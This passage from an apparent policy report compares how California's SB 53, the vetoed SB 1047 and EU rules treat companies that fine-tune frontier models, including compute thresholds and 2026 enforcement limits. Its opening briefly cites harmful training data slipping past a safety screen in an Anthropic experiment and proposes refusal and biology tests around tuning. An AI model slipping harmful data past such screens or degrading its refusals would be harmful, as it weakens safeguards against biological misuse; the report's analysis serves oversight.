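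Their proposal addresses the most obvious failure of a pure compute rule by considering the content of the training data. But the company doing the review has a financial reason to find nothing, and even an honest reviewer could miss harmful data, as the safety screen in Anthropic's experiment did. A sensible addition would be to require anyone tuning a model for the life sciences to test it before and after on a large, fixed set of refusal and biology questions. This would cost far less than a full evaluation.

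### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it applies to broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes operations used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The National Law Review reports that the law's duties are now in effect.

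A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model's help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

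California's law sets no compute threshold for "substantially modified", so a short tuning run that greatly changed a model's biology capabilities or refusals could count. That is an advantage over the one-third test. However, the law also leaves developers to judge what is substantial. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but another developer might argue that a gain of a few points on a protocol benchmark is only a minor update.

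The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the duty falls on companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. The most natural reading excludes a small company that tunes someone else's model, even though the tuned model is above 10²⁶ operations. The table applies both sets of rules to a model whose original training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Who tunes the model | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
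|---|---|---|
| The original developer, with any amount of compute | Still the same model, so the developer must keep assessing its risks | The developer must publish a report if the modification is substantial |
| Another company, with 3 × 10²⁴ operations | The company probably has no new duties | The company is probably not covered |
| Another company, with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | The company becomes the provider and must assess systemic risk | The company is probably a frontier developer and must publish a report |

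Most domain tuning by outsiders belongs in the middle row. The start-up's model from the earlier example isn't in the table because, at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it is too small for SB 53 to apply to anyone.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, explicitly covered outside modifiers. According to a California Assembly analysis, tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. That threshold is 30% of the computation for an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's third, but it would not have risen for larger models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The state's Department of Technology now reviews SB 53's definitions every year and can recommend changes to the legislature, so California could add a rule on modifiers later.

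### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's powers to enforce the EU rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can stop official distribution of an open-weight model, but it can't delete the copies that people already have.

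Providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. All three open-weight models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss came out before the 2025 date, so people could tune them for biology long before the original developers have to meet the full rules.

The Commission also depends on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. A regulator can test a tuned model's refusals and biological capabilities, but can't easily tell whether the tuning took 30% of the original compute or 35%.

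In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Both companies have offices, lawyers and revenue to lose, unlike someone who tunes an open-weight model at home and posts it under a false name. The Commission would have to identify that person before it could ask them for information.
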